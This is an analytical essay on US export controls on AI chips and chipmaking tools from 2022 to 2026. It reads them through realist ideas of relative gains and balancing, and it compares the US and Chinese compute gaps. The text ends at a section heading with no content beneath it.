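# US export controls on AI chips as relative-gains and balancing policy

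## What do the controls restrict, and what do "relative gains" and "balancing" mean?

US export controls on AI chips are federal rules that require a government licence to send certain high-performance processors, or the machines that make them, to China and some other destinations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It issued the first set on 7 October 2022 and has revised them several times since.

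Developers train and run the most capable AI systems on thousands of these chips working together. The number and performance of a country's chips therefore largely determine its compute, the processing power it has for AI. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips, and the controls cost them sales in China. Many analysts explain why the US accepts this loss with an idea from realism, the school of international relations that sees states as driven mainly by competition for power and security.

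### Gains, gaps and balancing

Kenneth Waltz gave the idea of relative gains its standard form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). In his account, states live under anarchy, meaning that no higher authority can enforce promises or rescue them. A trade may make both partners richer, but the one that gains more may later use the difference to buy weapons and coerce the other. An insecure state therefore looks at how an exchange divides the gains. Its absolute gain is what it gets regardless of what its partner gets, and its relative gain is what it gets compared with its partner.

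Joseph Grieco turned this into a formula in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), written against liberal scholars who assumed that states care only about their own payoff:

U = V − k(W − V)

In the equation U = V − k(W − V), U is the value a state places on an exchange, V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. Grieco assumed that k is always above zero, but low towards an ally and high towards an old adversary. If a sale has V = 2 and W = 5, then at k = 0.5 it yields U = 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and is worth making. At k = 1 it yields U = 2 − 3 = −1, so the state does better to refuse, even though the sale would make it richer. The break-even point is k = 2/3.

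That comparison is for a case where refusal leaves both sides with nothing. If the rival can buy substitutes worth 4 elsewhere, refusal at k = 1 gives U = 0 − 4 = −4, which is worse than the −1 from selling. If the substitutes are worth only 0.5, refusal gives U = −0.5, which is better than selling. Withholding goods therefore makes most sense at a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain with so few suppliers that they can cut others off.

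Balancing means acting to offset a rival's power. A state balances internally when it builds up its own strength, for example by subsidising domestic chip factories, and externally when it works with allies. Denial means keeping a rival from acquiring a capability. Export controls are a tool of denial, though a state may need allies to make them work.

### October 2022: chips, factories and foreign-made goods

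BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified the first rule by citing China's use of advanced computing for nuclear and missile design, military decision-making and surveillance. BIS argued that it could no longer rely on distinguishing military buyers from civilian ones because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" removes the barriers between them. The rule therefore restricts chips based on their technical performance, regardless of who the Chinese buyer is. The law firm Covington's briefing *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022) traced this approach to a speech National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan gave three weeks before the rule.

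The rule covered a chip only if it met two conditions. The first was a performance score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip could carry out each second by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. A chip reached that score with 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The second condition was an interconnect speed, the rate at which the chip exchanged data with other chips, of at least 600 gigabytes a second. BIS cared about this speed because developers split the training of a large model among many processors, which must keep exchanging results.

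An exporter may apply for a licence, but BIS reviews most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it refuses unless the applicant gives it a reason not to. BIS expected the new chip controls to bring in about 1,600 extra applications a year. Kendler (2022), then the BIS official in charge of export administration, told industry in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* that reviewers would also take foreign availability into account, which is the problem of substitutes in the worked example above.

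Most advanced chips are made in Taiwan and South Korea, so a rule limited to goods leaving the United States would have achieved little. BIS therefore used the foreign direct product rule, which brings a foreign-made chip under American jurisdiction if the maker used certain American software or technology to produce it, or if the factory, or a major component of it, is itself the product of such technology. The rule applies only if the seller knows that the chip is going to China. A processor that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes for a Chinese customer can need an American licence even if it never enters the United States. BIS wrote a second version of the rule for supercomputers, which it defined as systems of at least 100 petaflops (100 thousand trillion operations a second) at 64-bit precision within 41,600 cubic feet. A third version covers 28 Chinese organisations already on the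 Entity List, the US register of foreign parties that face special licence requirements.

The remaining provisions aim at China's ability to make such chips itself. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) set out which Chinese factories count as advanced:

- those making logic chips with modern three-dimensional transistors at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or below (smaller numbers mean newer processes)
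- those making working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or less
- those making flash storage with 128 layers or more

An exporter needs a licence to send such a factory any item under American jurisdiction, including spare parts. BIS presumes denial for Chinese-owned plants and decides case by case for plants that American or allied companies own in China. Exporters also need a licence to send certain machines to any Chinese factory, or to send components to Chinese firms that are trying to build their own machines. American citizens, residents and companies need a licence to service or support the advanced factories, even if every item involved is foreign.

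The provisions on equipment took effect on 7 October 2022, those on American persons on 12 October and those on chips on 21 October. When companies complained about the haste, BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key machines and stockpile parts.

The Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron are among the main suppliers of chipmaking machines, so denial here depended on external balancing. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a Washington think tank's guide to the Biden-era rules, records that after American diplomacy in March 2023 the Netherlands agreed to restrict its most advanced deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Japan adopted equivalent restrictions.

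### October 2023: why the A800 and H800 passed, and what caught them

Because the rule covered only chips that exceeded both limits, a designer could avoid it by lowering one number. Nvidia did this with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 made for the Chinese market. By Nvidia's specifications, the A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 4,992 on the BIS scale, and exchanges data at 600 gigabytes a second. The A800 had the same processing performance but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 also kept the H100's processing performance, which was more than three times the limit, but had slower data transfer. Both were legal to sell, and BIS concluded that such chips were nearly comparable to the restricted ones for training AI models.

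BIS's revision of 17 October 2023, in force from 17 November, dropped the interconnect condition. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explained the criteria that replaced it. Total processing performance (TPP) is essentially the old performance figure renamed. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's advanced logic circuitry, and is a proxy for how modern the chip is. BIS also considers whether the maker designs or markets the chip for data centres. The thresholds for chips designed or marketed for data centres are as follows.

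| TPP | Performance density | Needed for export to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | Full licence, presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Full licence, presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Expedited licence, applied for 25 days ahead |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Expedited licence, applied for 25 days ahead |
| Anything lower | | No licence under these criteria |

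Accounts differ on which change brought the redesigned chips under the controls. The trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily reported that officials credited the density threshold, while CSET points to the removal of the interconnect test. The chips' TPP figures favour CSET's account, because the A800's TPP of 4,992 exceeds the first threshold in the table regardless of density, and the H800's is several times that threshold.

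The density limit is aimed at smaller chips. BIS feared that Chinese firms would buy many modest processors and connect them, but a TPP limit of 1,600 alone would also have covered old and discontinued products. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7 and needs a full licence, while a chip with the same TPP and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 2.5 and can be exported freely. Gaming chips never need a full licence under these criteria, though the fastest need the expedited one.

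The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, to stop chips reaching China through third parties. In addition, any company headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo now needed a licence to obtain the chips anywhere in the world. A Tencent subsidiary in Germany, for example, could no longer buy H100s without a licence, though it could still rent time on H100s that somebody else owned. CSET expected BIS to turn to this gap next.

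### Memory chips and the AI Diffusion Rule

In December 2024 BIS extended its controls from processors to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), barring sales to China of the generation called HBM2E and everything above it. A fast processor sits idle if data reach it too slowly. HBM speeds up the transfer by stacking layers of memory chips and placing the stack next to the processor. CSIS puts the improvement at more than 130-fold, from 25 gigabytes a second with conventional memory to 3.35 terabytes a second. SK Hynix (53 percent), Samsung (38 percent) and Micron (9 percent) supplied the entire market in 2023. Although SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, the market was still a chokepoint, and Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered HBM2E.

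The same package added 140 companies to the Entity List and extended American jurisdiction to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment, in some cases because it contained a single American chip. Until then, an equipment maker could legally supply an advanced Chinese factory from a plant outside the United States, as long as no American took part.

The Biden administration's last measure went much further. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. About 18 close allies could have bought chips almost freely, embargoed countries could have bought none, and most others would have faced a national ceiling of 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. The rule would also have controlled the weights of certain advanced AI models, which are the learned numbers that determine what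 a model can do. Industry and American allies protested, according to Morrison Foerster's law-firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia had designed a chip, the H20, to fit beneath the 2023 thresholds. Its TPP of 2,368 is just short of 2,400 and its density of about 2.9 is just short of 3.2, so it needed no licence. In April 2025 the government left the thresholds unchanged but wrote to Nvidia requiring a licence for the H20, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The 2022 rule lets BIS inform a company individually that a given export needs a licence. The ban lasted until July, when the administration told Nvidia that it would grant licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government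 15 percent of its revenue from the sales.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent going to the US government. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit above which BIS had presumed denial.

A BIS rule of January 2026 implemented the announcement. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 fits within both limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips do not (the B200 has a TPP of 36,000). The exporter must show that the sales will not cause a shortage for American customers, an independent US laboratory must test the chips, and the volume sold to China may not exceed half the volume sold to customers in the United States.

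Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, estimated that recent changes to the controls could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. This 6.7-fold reduction matches the ratio of the H200's TPP to the H20's. But the H200 still needs a licence, so the smaller gap describes what China may buy with permission.

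### November 2026: renting chips abroad

The gap that CSET pointed out in 2023 stayed open for three years. BIS closed much of it with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the day the Federal Register published it. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" throughout because an executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with that term. According to BIS's announcement (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release.

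The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will provide significant compute to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS reviews these applications case by case. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, which is roughly 760 H100s. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked to share work, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a Chinese customer's computing among connected sites. Recommender systems like those that online shops and social media use are exempt.

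The duty continues after delivery, so an operator that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence if it later takes on Chinese customers above the threshold. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions".

The rule extends a general licence requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as well, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, and the Commerce Secretary may add further countries. The rule also gives chip factories and packaging firms fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they are making for certain foreign designers falls outside the controls. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion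 Rule, which had remained in the regulations, unenforced, for eighteen months after the May 2025 announcement. Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

BIS wrote the rule to cover the shipment and use of chips because its licensing powers apply to transfers of goods, software and technology, and renting computing time doesn't move any hardware. Some of BIS's claims about the legal status of data centres that served Chinese customers before the rule are "contestable", according to Morrison Foerster. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would settle the matter by adding remote access to the 2018 statute. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to carry a means of verifying their location, to curb smuggling. The MATCH Act would press allied governments to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with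 the American ones.

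## Are the controls relative-gains policy, balancing or something else?

Three weeks before BIS issued its first rule, Jake Sullivan announced a change in the aim of export controls. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States had previously worked to a "sliding scale" on which a lead of a couple of generations was enough. He now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

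The old policy already measured American strength against a rival's, but it aimed only to stay two generations ahead, so the United States could sell anything older and take the profit. Sullivan changed the aim to the largest possible lead, which makes every improvement in the rival's position a loss, however far behind the rival is. In Grieco's equation, this change raised k, the state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, for chips.

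Sullivan named only computing, biotechnology and clean energy as fields of particular importance, not trade in general. This focus is compatible with realism, because in Waltz's account a partner's gains matter when the partner can turn them into force. Robert Powell modeled this point formally in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991). In his model, relative gains obstruct cooperation only when using force is a serious option. Advanced chips fit that condition better than most goods.

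### The four chokepoints

Gregory Allen, who ran the AI governance project at CSIS, read the October 2022 rule as a set of measures that each blocked a way around the others. His *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, written soon after the rule appeared, begins with an objection to banning Nvidia's best chips. Nvidia had about 95 percent of AI chip sales in China, and Chinese designers had too few customers to catch up. A ban would give them those customers and the revenue to improve.

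Allen thought the reasoning sound as far as it went. But he argued that the October rule met it by cutting China off at four chokepoints:

- AI chips, where Nvidia's advantage rests on its CUDA programming software as well as its hardware.
- Chip design software, which comes mainly from three companies based in the United States. A Chinese designer might use an old or pirated copy, but factories abroad that depend on American tools may not make its advanced AI chips.
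- Chipmaking equipment, which needs spare parts and visits from the supplier's engineers long after the sale.
- Components for that equipment, without which Chinese toolmakers would have to start almost from scratch.

The last three measures were meant to keep China from making its own substitutes, and they make the rule look like a deliberate attempt to preserve a gap.

Allen also made a stronger claim, that Washington was trying to "actively degrade China's technological maturity below its current level". His main evidence was the treatment of SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips. SMIC had begun mass production at 14 nanometres only that year, eight years after Intel. The rule denied its 14-nanometre plant even the older equipment that other Chinese factories could still buy. Allen concluded that the United States wanted to put that production line and the most advanced plants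 of YMTC, a memory-chip maker, out of business.

He inferred this aim from the design of the rule. Sullivan had spoken of a large lead, which the United States could also obtain by moving faster. The inference is reasonable for existing plants, because a government that wanted only to stop further progress could have let them keep buying parts. It is weaker for Chinese AI as a whole, because Allen expected Washington to hold the chip thresholds constant while the rest of the world advanced, which would leave China behind without taking away what it already had.

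### An earlier plan: deny the tools and sell the chips

*The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan 2021), written for CSET nearly two years before the rule, surveyed the industry to find where the United States and its allies had most leverage. Khan turned the survey into advice in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021). China was giving its chip industry about $15 billion a year in subsidies. Of an initial $12.7 billion, 65 percent had gone to factories, 17 percent to chip designers, and 8 percent to equipment and materials combined, so the new factories would need foreign tools even if they succeeded.

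Khan therefore recommended a presumption of denial for advanced lithography machines, certain materials used with them and software that factories need. He wanted allies, above all Japan and the Netherlands, to join because unilateral controls fail where other suppliers exist. But he recommended that the allies "broadly permit" sales of finished chips for peaceful commercial use and refuse them for purposes such as military AI, nuclear weapons design and surveillance. If China had to import its best chips, the allies would have leverage over how it used them. He also listed controls on cloud access as an option, more than five years before BIS adopted them.

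The Biden administration followed the advice on tools but rejected it on chips. The disagreement over chips reflects two ideas of how a chokepoint gives a state power. Khan wanted to keep China dependent, which requires continued sales, because a customer who cannot buy has a strong reason to develop another source. Sullivan wanted the widest possible lead, which sales reduce. Both aims concern relative power, so the realist reading alone does not settle whether Nvidia should sell to China.

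### Putting a number on the lead

Representative John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in August 2025 as chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). He asked for a cap on China's total compute at 10 percent of America's. Under his proposal, American firms could sell China only chips marginally better than those it made in commercial quantities. He complained that the Biden rules limited the quality of each chip but did too little to limit the total, so China could accumulate large numbers of permitted chips. He wanted an "ever-widening gap". A constant ratio can produce one if both countries' compute grows. For example, if America's total rises from 100 to 200 and China's from 10 to 20, the gap grows from 90 to 180.

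In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) suggested a looser target of about 8 or 9 to 1. They put the current ratio between 9 and 12 to 1, so their target would leave room for some sales. They took the Trump administration's wish to export as given. Both work at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and Phillips-Robins had advised Biden's Commerce Secretary.

Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10, a ratio of 10 to 1. Exports equal to a quarter of China's stock add 2.5 units, and the ratio falls to 100 ÷ 12.5, or 8 to 1. This assumes that Nvidia makes the exported chips in addition to those it would have sold at home. If it diverts them from American buyers instead, the United States has only 97.5 units and the ratio falls to 97.5 ÷ 12.5, or 7.8 to 1.

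Equal gains also hurt the leader on this measure. If the trade gave each country 2.5 more units, the ratio would fall to 8.2 to 1, even though the gap between their gains in Grieco's equation would be zero. To keep the ratio at 10 to 1, the United States would need to gain ten units of compute for every unit it sold.

In April 2026 Moolenaar proposed a much stricter limit in his SCALE Act (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards*, 2026). The Commerce Department would presumptively deny any sale that raised US adversaries' stock of AI hardware above 5 percent of the American stock, a ratio of 20 to 1. The table shows how many units each proposal would let American firms sell, assuming that China is the only adversary and that exports don't reduce the supply to American buyers.

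| Proposal | Minimum ratio | Room for exports: US 100, China 10 | Room for exports: US 200, China 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips-Robins and Tan | 8 or 9 to 1 | 2.5 or 1.1 | 10 or 7.2 |
| Moolenaar's letter to Lutnick | 10 to 1 | 0 | 5 |
| SCALE Act | 20 to 1 | 0, already over the limit | 0, already over the limit |

At today's ratio, then, the SCALE Act would presume denial for every application. The draft text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), also commits the United States to keeping adversaries reliant on American hardware, partly by crowding out their own chipmakers. That aim is hard to reconcile with a presumption of denial, because American firms cannot crowd out competitors in a market where they may not sell. The draft also addresses the 7.8 to 1 case by requiring exporters to certify that a sale neither delayed American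 orders nor diverted factory capacity from them.

The January 2026 rule sets a weaker limit. It caps chip sales to China at half of American sales of the same chip, which Phillips-Robins and Tan calculated could allow up to 2 million H200s. If American buyers added 20 units of H200s and Chinese buyers added 10, the ratio in the example would fall to 6 to 1 (120 to 20).

Any such target requires officials to know how much compute China has. Published estimates of Huawei's production in 2025 differ by a factor of four, and nobody knows the smuggling rate with much confidence. Chips also last for years, so a mistaken approval would affect the balance long after officials had corrected the estimate.

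### Can the stronger state balance?

In Waltz's theory, states balance against the strongest power because it is the most able to dominate them. The United States has about ten times China's compute, which makes it the stronger power in this field, so on a strict reading its controls are not balancing. They look more like prevention, in which a leading state acts while it is still ahead because it expects the gap to close. China's subsidies for its own chip industry fit Waltz's idea of internal balancing much better.

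John Mearsheimer's version of realism fits American behaviour more closely. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he argued that a state that dominates its own region tries to stop any rival from dominating another. He applied this argument to China two decades before the chip controls and concluded that the United States had a strong interest in slower Chinese growth. Sullivan's wish for the largest possible lead is what one would expect from such a state.

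Some scholars nevertheless call the controls balancing. *China as a Threat and Balancing Behavior in the Realm of Emerging Technologies* (Papageorgiou, Can and Vieira 2024) uses the theory from Stephen Walt's *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). Walt argued that states balance against threats, which depend on a state's total power, its proximity, its offensive capabilities and how aggressive others think it is. A weaker state can therefore provoke balancing if its intentions look bad enough. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that the AI contest would decide whether the technology served systems that restrain power or systems that concentrate it. He was describing a threat of this kind, one that comes from China's form of government as well as its strength.

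Papageorgiou and her colleagues classified Western policy towards Chinese technology from 2017 to 2023 by intensity. They counted diplomatic coordination as low-intensity external balancing, bans and export controls as moderate, and alignments such as AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, as high. They acknowledged that a theory based on power alone would predict balancing against "the strongest actor in the system, which is still the US", and concluded that threat explains the policy better than power does.

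The three scholars show that many governments restricted Chinese technology, but they are less persuasive about why. Their study classes export controls as balancing from the start, so finding export controls cannot confirm that states balance. They concede that most of the countries were already American allies, and they describe Washington pressing several of them to ban Huawei equipment. A government that follows the strongest state under pressure may be bandwagoning, which in Walt's theory means siding with a dominant power to appease it or share in its success. They cite an agreement between Germany and TSMC to show that some cooperation happens without Washington, but a company's decision to build a factory reveals little about alliances.

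The narrower term "negative balancing" avoids part of the difficulty. In *Undermining Adversaries* (2012), Kai He distinguished positive balancing, in which a state adds to its own strength, from negative balancing, in which it reduces a rival's. Denying China chips is negative balancing whichever state is stronger. The term describes the method well but leaves open Waltz's question of who acts against whom.

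### Other explanations for the controls

The official explanation for the controls is military, and their breadth is consistent with it. In 2015 the Obama administration barred Intel from selling its Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. According to CSIS, the university still built new supercomputers with the banned chips, which shell companies bought on the military's behalf. If any civilian buyer may be a front, a government concerned only about the Chinese military still has to restrict sales to civilian buyers.

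Sullivan's speech is better evidence of a wider purpose. He described computing as a source of economic growth as well as military modernisation, and said that preserving America's edge was both a domestic and a national security matter. He also called for "as large of a lead as possible", which sets no limit, whereas a strictly military policy would have an obvious stopping point at the level of compute where Chinese weapons or intelligence become more dangerous.

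In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued that global economic networks tend to run through a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can spy on others or cut them off. This explains how Washington can stop a Taiwanese factory from supplying a Chinese customer. It does not by itself explain why Washington used that power against China in 2022, and a realist can accept the whole argument.

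Anu Bradford, Eileen Li and Matthew Waxman argue in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* that each power's political and legal institutions affect how it competes. American export controls give this view some support. Congress has delegated so much authority that the executive could block the H20 and agree to license it three months later without a vote. China did not become less threatening in those months, so a theory based only on the balance of power cannot explain the reversal. Congress has since tried to recover some control. The AI Overwatch Act would give two committees 30 days to review chip licences and possibly block them, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, opposed it.

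Corporate lobbying could push policy toward tighter or looser controls. Nvidia loses revenue when Washington blocks a sale, but American AI developers and cloud companies gain when their Chinese competitors lack compute. Moolenaar made that argument to Lutnick in 2025, naming Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and others as firms that exports would undermine. Explaining the controls by lobbying therefore requires evidence of which companies had influence at the time, not just evidence that some company benefited.

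### Why sell chips for a share of the revenue?

Several of these explanations are hard to reconcile with the sales to China that the Trump administration approved in 2025 and 2026. The military explanation fits them least well. BIS restricted every Chinese buyer because of China's military-civil fusion, which China has not abandoned. Yet the approved H200 has about the same processing performance as the H100, which BIS had barred for that reason.

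Realism can explain a willingness to sell if China has good substitutes. Media accounts attributed the H200 decision partly to Huawei's claimed progress. According to Nellis's report for Reuters, Moolenaar replied that Huawei had obtained the chip in question illegally from Taiwanese and South Korean suppliers, and that its next one, made entirely in China, would probably be worse. By Phillips-Robins and Tan's figures, the H200 has about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50 percent more memory bandwidth. China could not have bought an equivalent at home, so the sales improve its relative position.

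The administration's own case is closer to Khan's. Officials argue that exports win market share for American companies while the United States keeps its lead in hardware, and they reportedly planned to sell chips about 18 months behind the best. Phillips-Robins and Tan see this as a return to the fixed lead that Sullivan had abandoned. The 2026 policy is in one respect closer to Khan's advice than the 2022 policy was, because it lets China buy some good chips while keeping the controls on chipmaking equipment. However, Khan wanted sales to depend on how the buyer would use the chips, and he did not propose that the government take a share of the proceeds.

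No version of realism accounts for the 25 percent cut. If Nvidia pays it out of profit, it moves money from an American company to the American government and leaves the national gain unchanged. If Nvidia raises its prices, China pays more but still gets the compute. The payment makes most sense as a domestic bargain, in which a company regains a market and the president can point to revenue. That favours lobbying and executive discretion as the explanation, though the evidence is the form of the deal, not a record of how officials reached it.

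Diplomacy mattered too. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for possible export-control violations. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China during a fragile trade truce, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). If so, the government was weighing relative gains against other goals.

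The rule on remote access came out that same month, a few days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive following scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quoted a Wall Street Journal report that treated the rule as a sign that the affair had influenced policy. The timing fits the view that Nvidia's standing in Washington had held the controls back. But Huang's resignation explains the rule's timing better than its content, since the House had passed a bill on remote access in January and CSET had identified the gap in 2023.

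## Have the controls kept China behind?

Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead, so the test of the controls is the size of the US lead over China, however much China has advanced in absolute terms. One can measure that lead by comparing the two countries' best chips, total compute or best AI models. In 2026 the gaps in chips and compute are large and growing. The gap in models is a matter of months and has probably shrunk since early 2025.

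### The gap in chips and compute

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) rated Huawei's 910C at 0.76 of an Nvidia H100 and Nvidia's B200 and B300 at about 2.5, or 3.3 times as powerful as the 910C. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) put the gap at five times and projected that it would reach seventeen times by late 2027. Its figure is probably higher because it compared total processing performance (TPP), and Nvidia's newest chips score best on very low-precision numbers. Both estimates rely on published specifications, but researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek found that the 910C delivers only about 60 percent of an H100's performance in practice.

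CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of 3.1 to 1. The compute ratio is roughly 10 to 1 because the average American chip does about three times as much work. About 1.9 million of China's chips were H20s and similar models. An H20 has 15 percent of an H100's total processing performance, so 1.9 million H20s are equivalent to about 285,000 H100s by that measure.

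CSIS's count is a forecast that assumed planned deliveries to China would go ahead and left out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI used customs records instead, since plants in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports that Epoch found China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of the compute. The United States acquired 72 percent of the compute added since 2022 and 78 percent of that added in the first half of 2026. Shares of 72 and 10 percent imply a US lead over China of about 7 to 1, so the usual figure of 10 to 1 may be somewhat high.

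National totals may matter less than how many chips one developer can gather in one place. CSIS thought China could already match the largest American training clusters of the time, at about 100,000 chips, and might keep pace as they grew to 300,000 or more. Cottier and Bye's study of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, suggests that China has not kept pace. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, calculated how much power the buildings could use, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips filled them. Their estimate was 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the largest American site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. But Chinese developers can train a model across several sites, and CSIS reported that some already do.

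### Why Huawei cannot match Nvidia

The Council on Foreign Relations traced Huawei's weakness to manufacturing. The controls bar Huawei from using TSMC, so it depends on SMIC, which cannot buy the machines it needs to move beyond 7 nanometres. Nvidia last used 7-nanometre technology for the A100, in 2020. Huawei's published plans show the effect. Its new chips for 2026 have a lower total processing performance (TPP) than the 910C, and it plans no chip better than Nvidia's H200 until the end of 2027, more than three years after Nvidia began selling the H200.

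Memory is another constraint. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, estimated that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million AI dies (bare chips before packaging) in 2025 but complete only 200,000 to 300,000 processors, because the December 2024 controls had left it short of high-bandwidth memory.

Huawei hopes to make up for lower quality with quantity. The Commerce Department expected it to make 200,000 chips in 2025, while people familiar with Huawei's plans put the figure at 300,000 to 400,000. The Council on Foreign Relations also considered 800,000, a deliberately generous assumption. The table converts these figures to H100 equivalents using Cottier and Bye's rates. Nvidia made about 4.5 million chips that year. If four-fifths were Blackwells, counted as 2.5 H100s each, and the rest counted as one each, its output was about 9.9 million H100 equivalents.

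| Huawei's output in 2025 | H100 equivalents | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 152,000 | 1.5% |
| 400,000 | 304,000 | 3.1% |
| 800,000 | 608,000 | 6.1% |

The dispute therefore matters little for the comparison with Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations, using its own method, put Huawei at 5 percent of Nvidia in the highest case, and expected that share to fall to 2 percent in 2027 even if Huawei made four million chips that year.

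Later evidence points towards the higher output. Cottier and Bye cited an estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, though it began shipping that model in volume only in 2025. But many of those chips may contain dies from Taiwan's TSMC, which made nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024 in breach of the controls. Strong sales in 2025 could therefore reflect a stockpile that Huawei cannot replenish.

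The Council on Foreign Relations, which was arguing against H200 sales, compared one Chinese company with one American company. Other Chinese designers would add to China's total, and Google's and Amazon's chips would add to America's.

### What SMIC might have become

Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, argued in *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that without the controls on chipmaking equipment, SMIC would probably have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. SMIC was due to receive its first extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest circuit patterns, in 2019. Under American pressure, the Dutch government blocked the sale by ASML, the only manufacturer. Miller thought that SMIC would otherwise have bought many more and that Beijing would have increased its subsidies. He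 thought Western firms, expecting lower profits, would then have invested less, as they have in older kinds of chips for which China can buy the tools freely.

SMIC would almost certainly be stronger with EUV machines, but it might not be in second place. Intel and Samsung have the machines and still trail TSMC badly. The Dutch government also blocked EUV sales to SMIC about three years before the October 2022 rule, so much of the credit for holding SMIC at 7 nanometres should go to that earlier, narrower measure.

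That limit may not last. SMIC surprised many experts in 2022 by reaching 7 nanometres with older machines, printing each complex pattern in several simpler exposures. According to CSIS, Huawei reportedly has its own EUV prototype and hopes to use it for volume production in 2027.

### Why the gap between models is so much smaller

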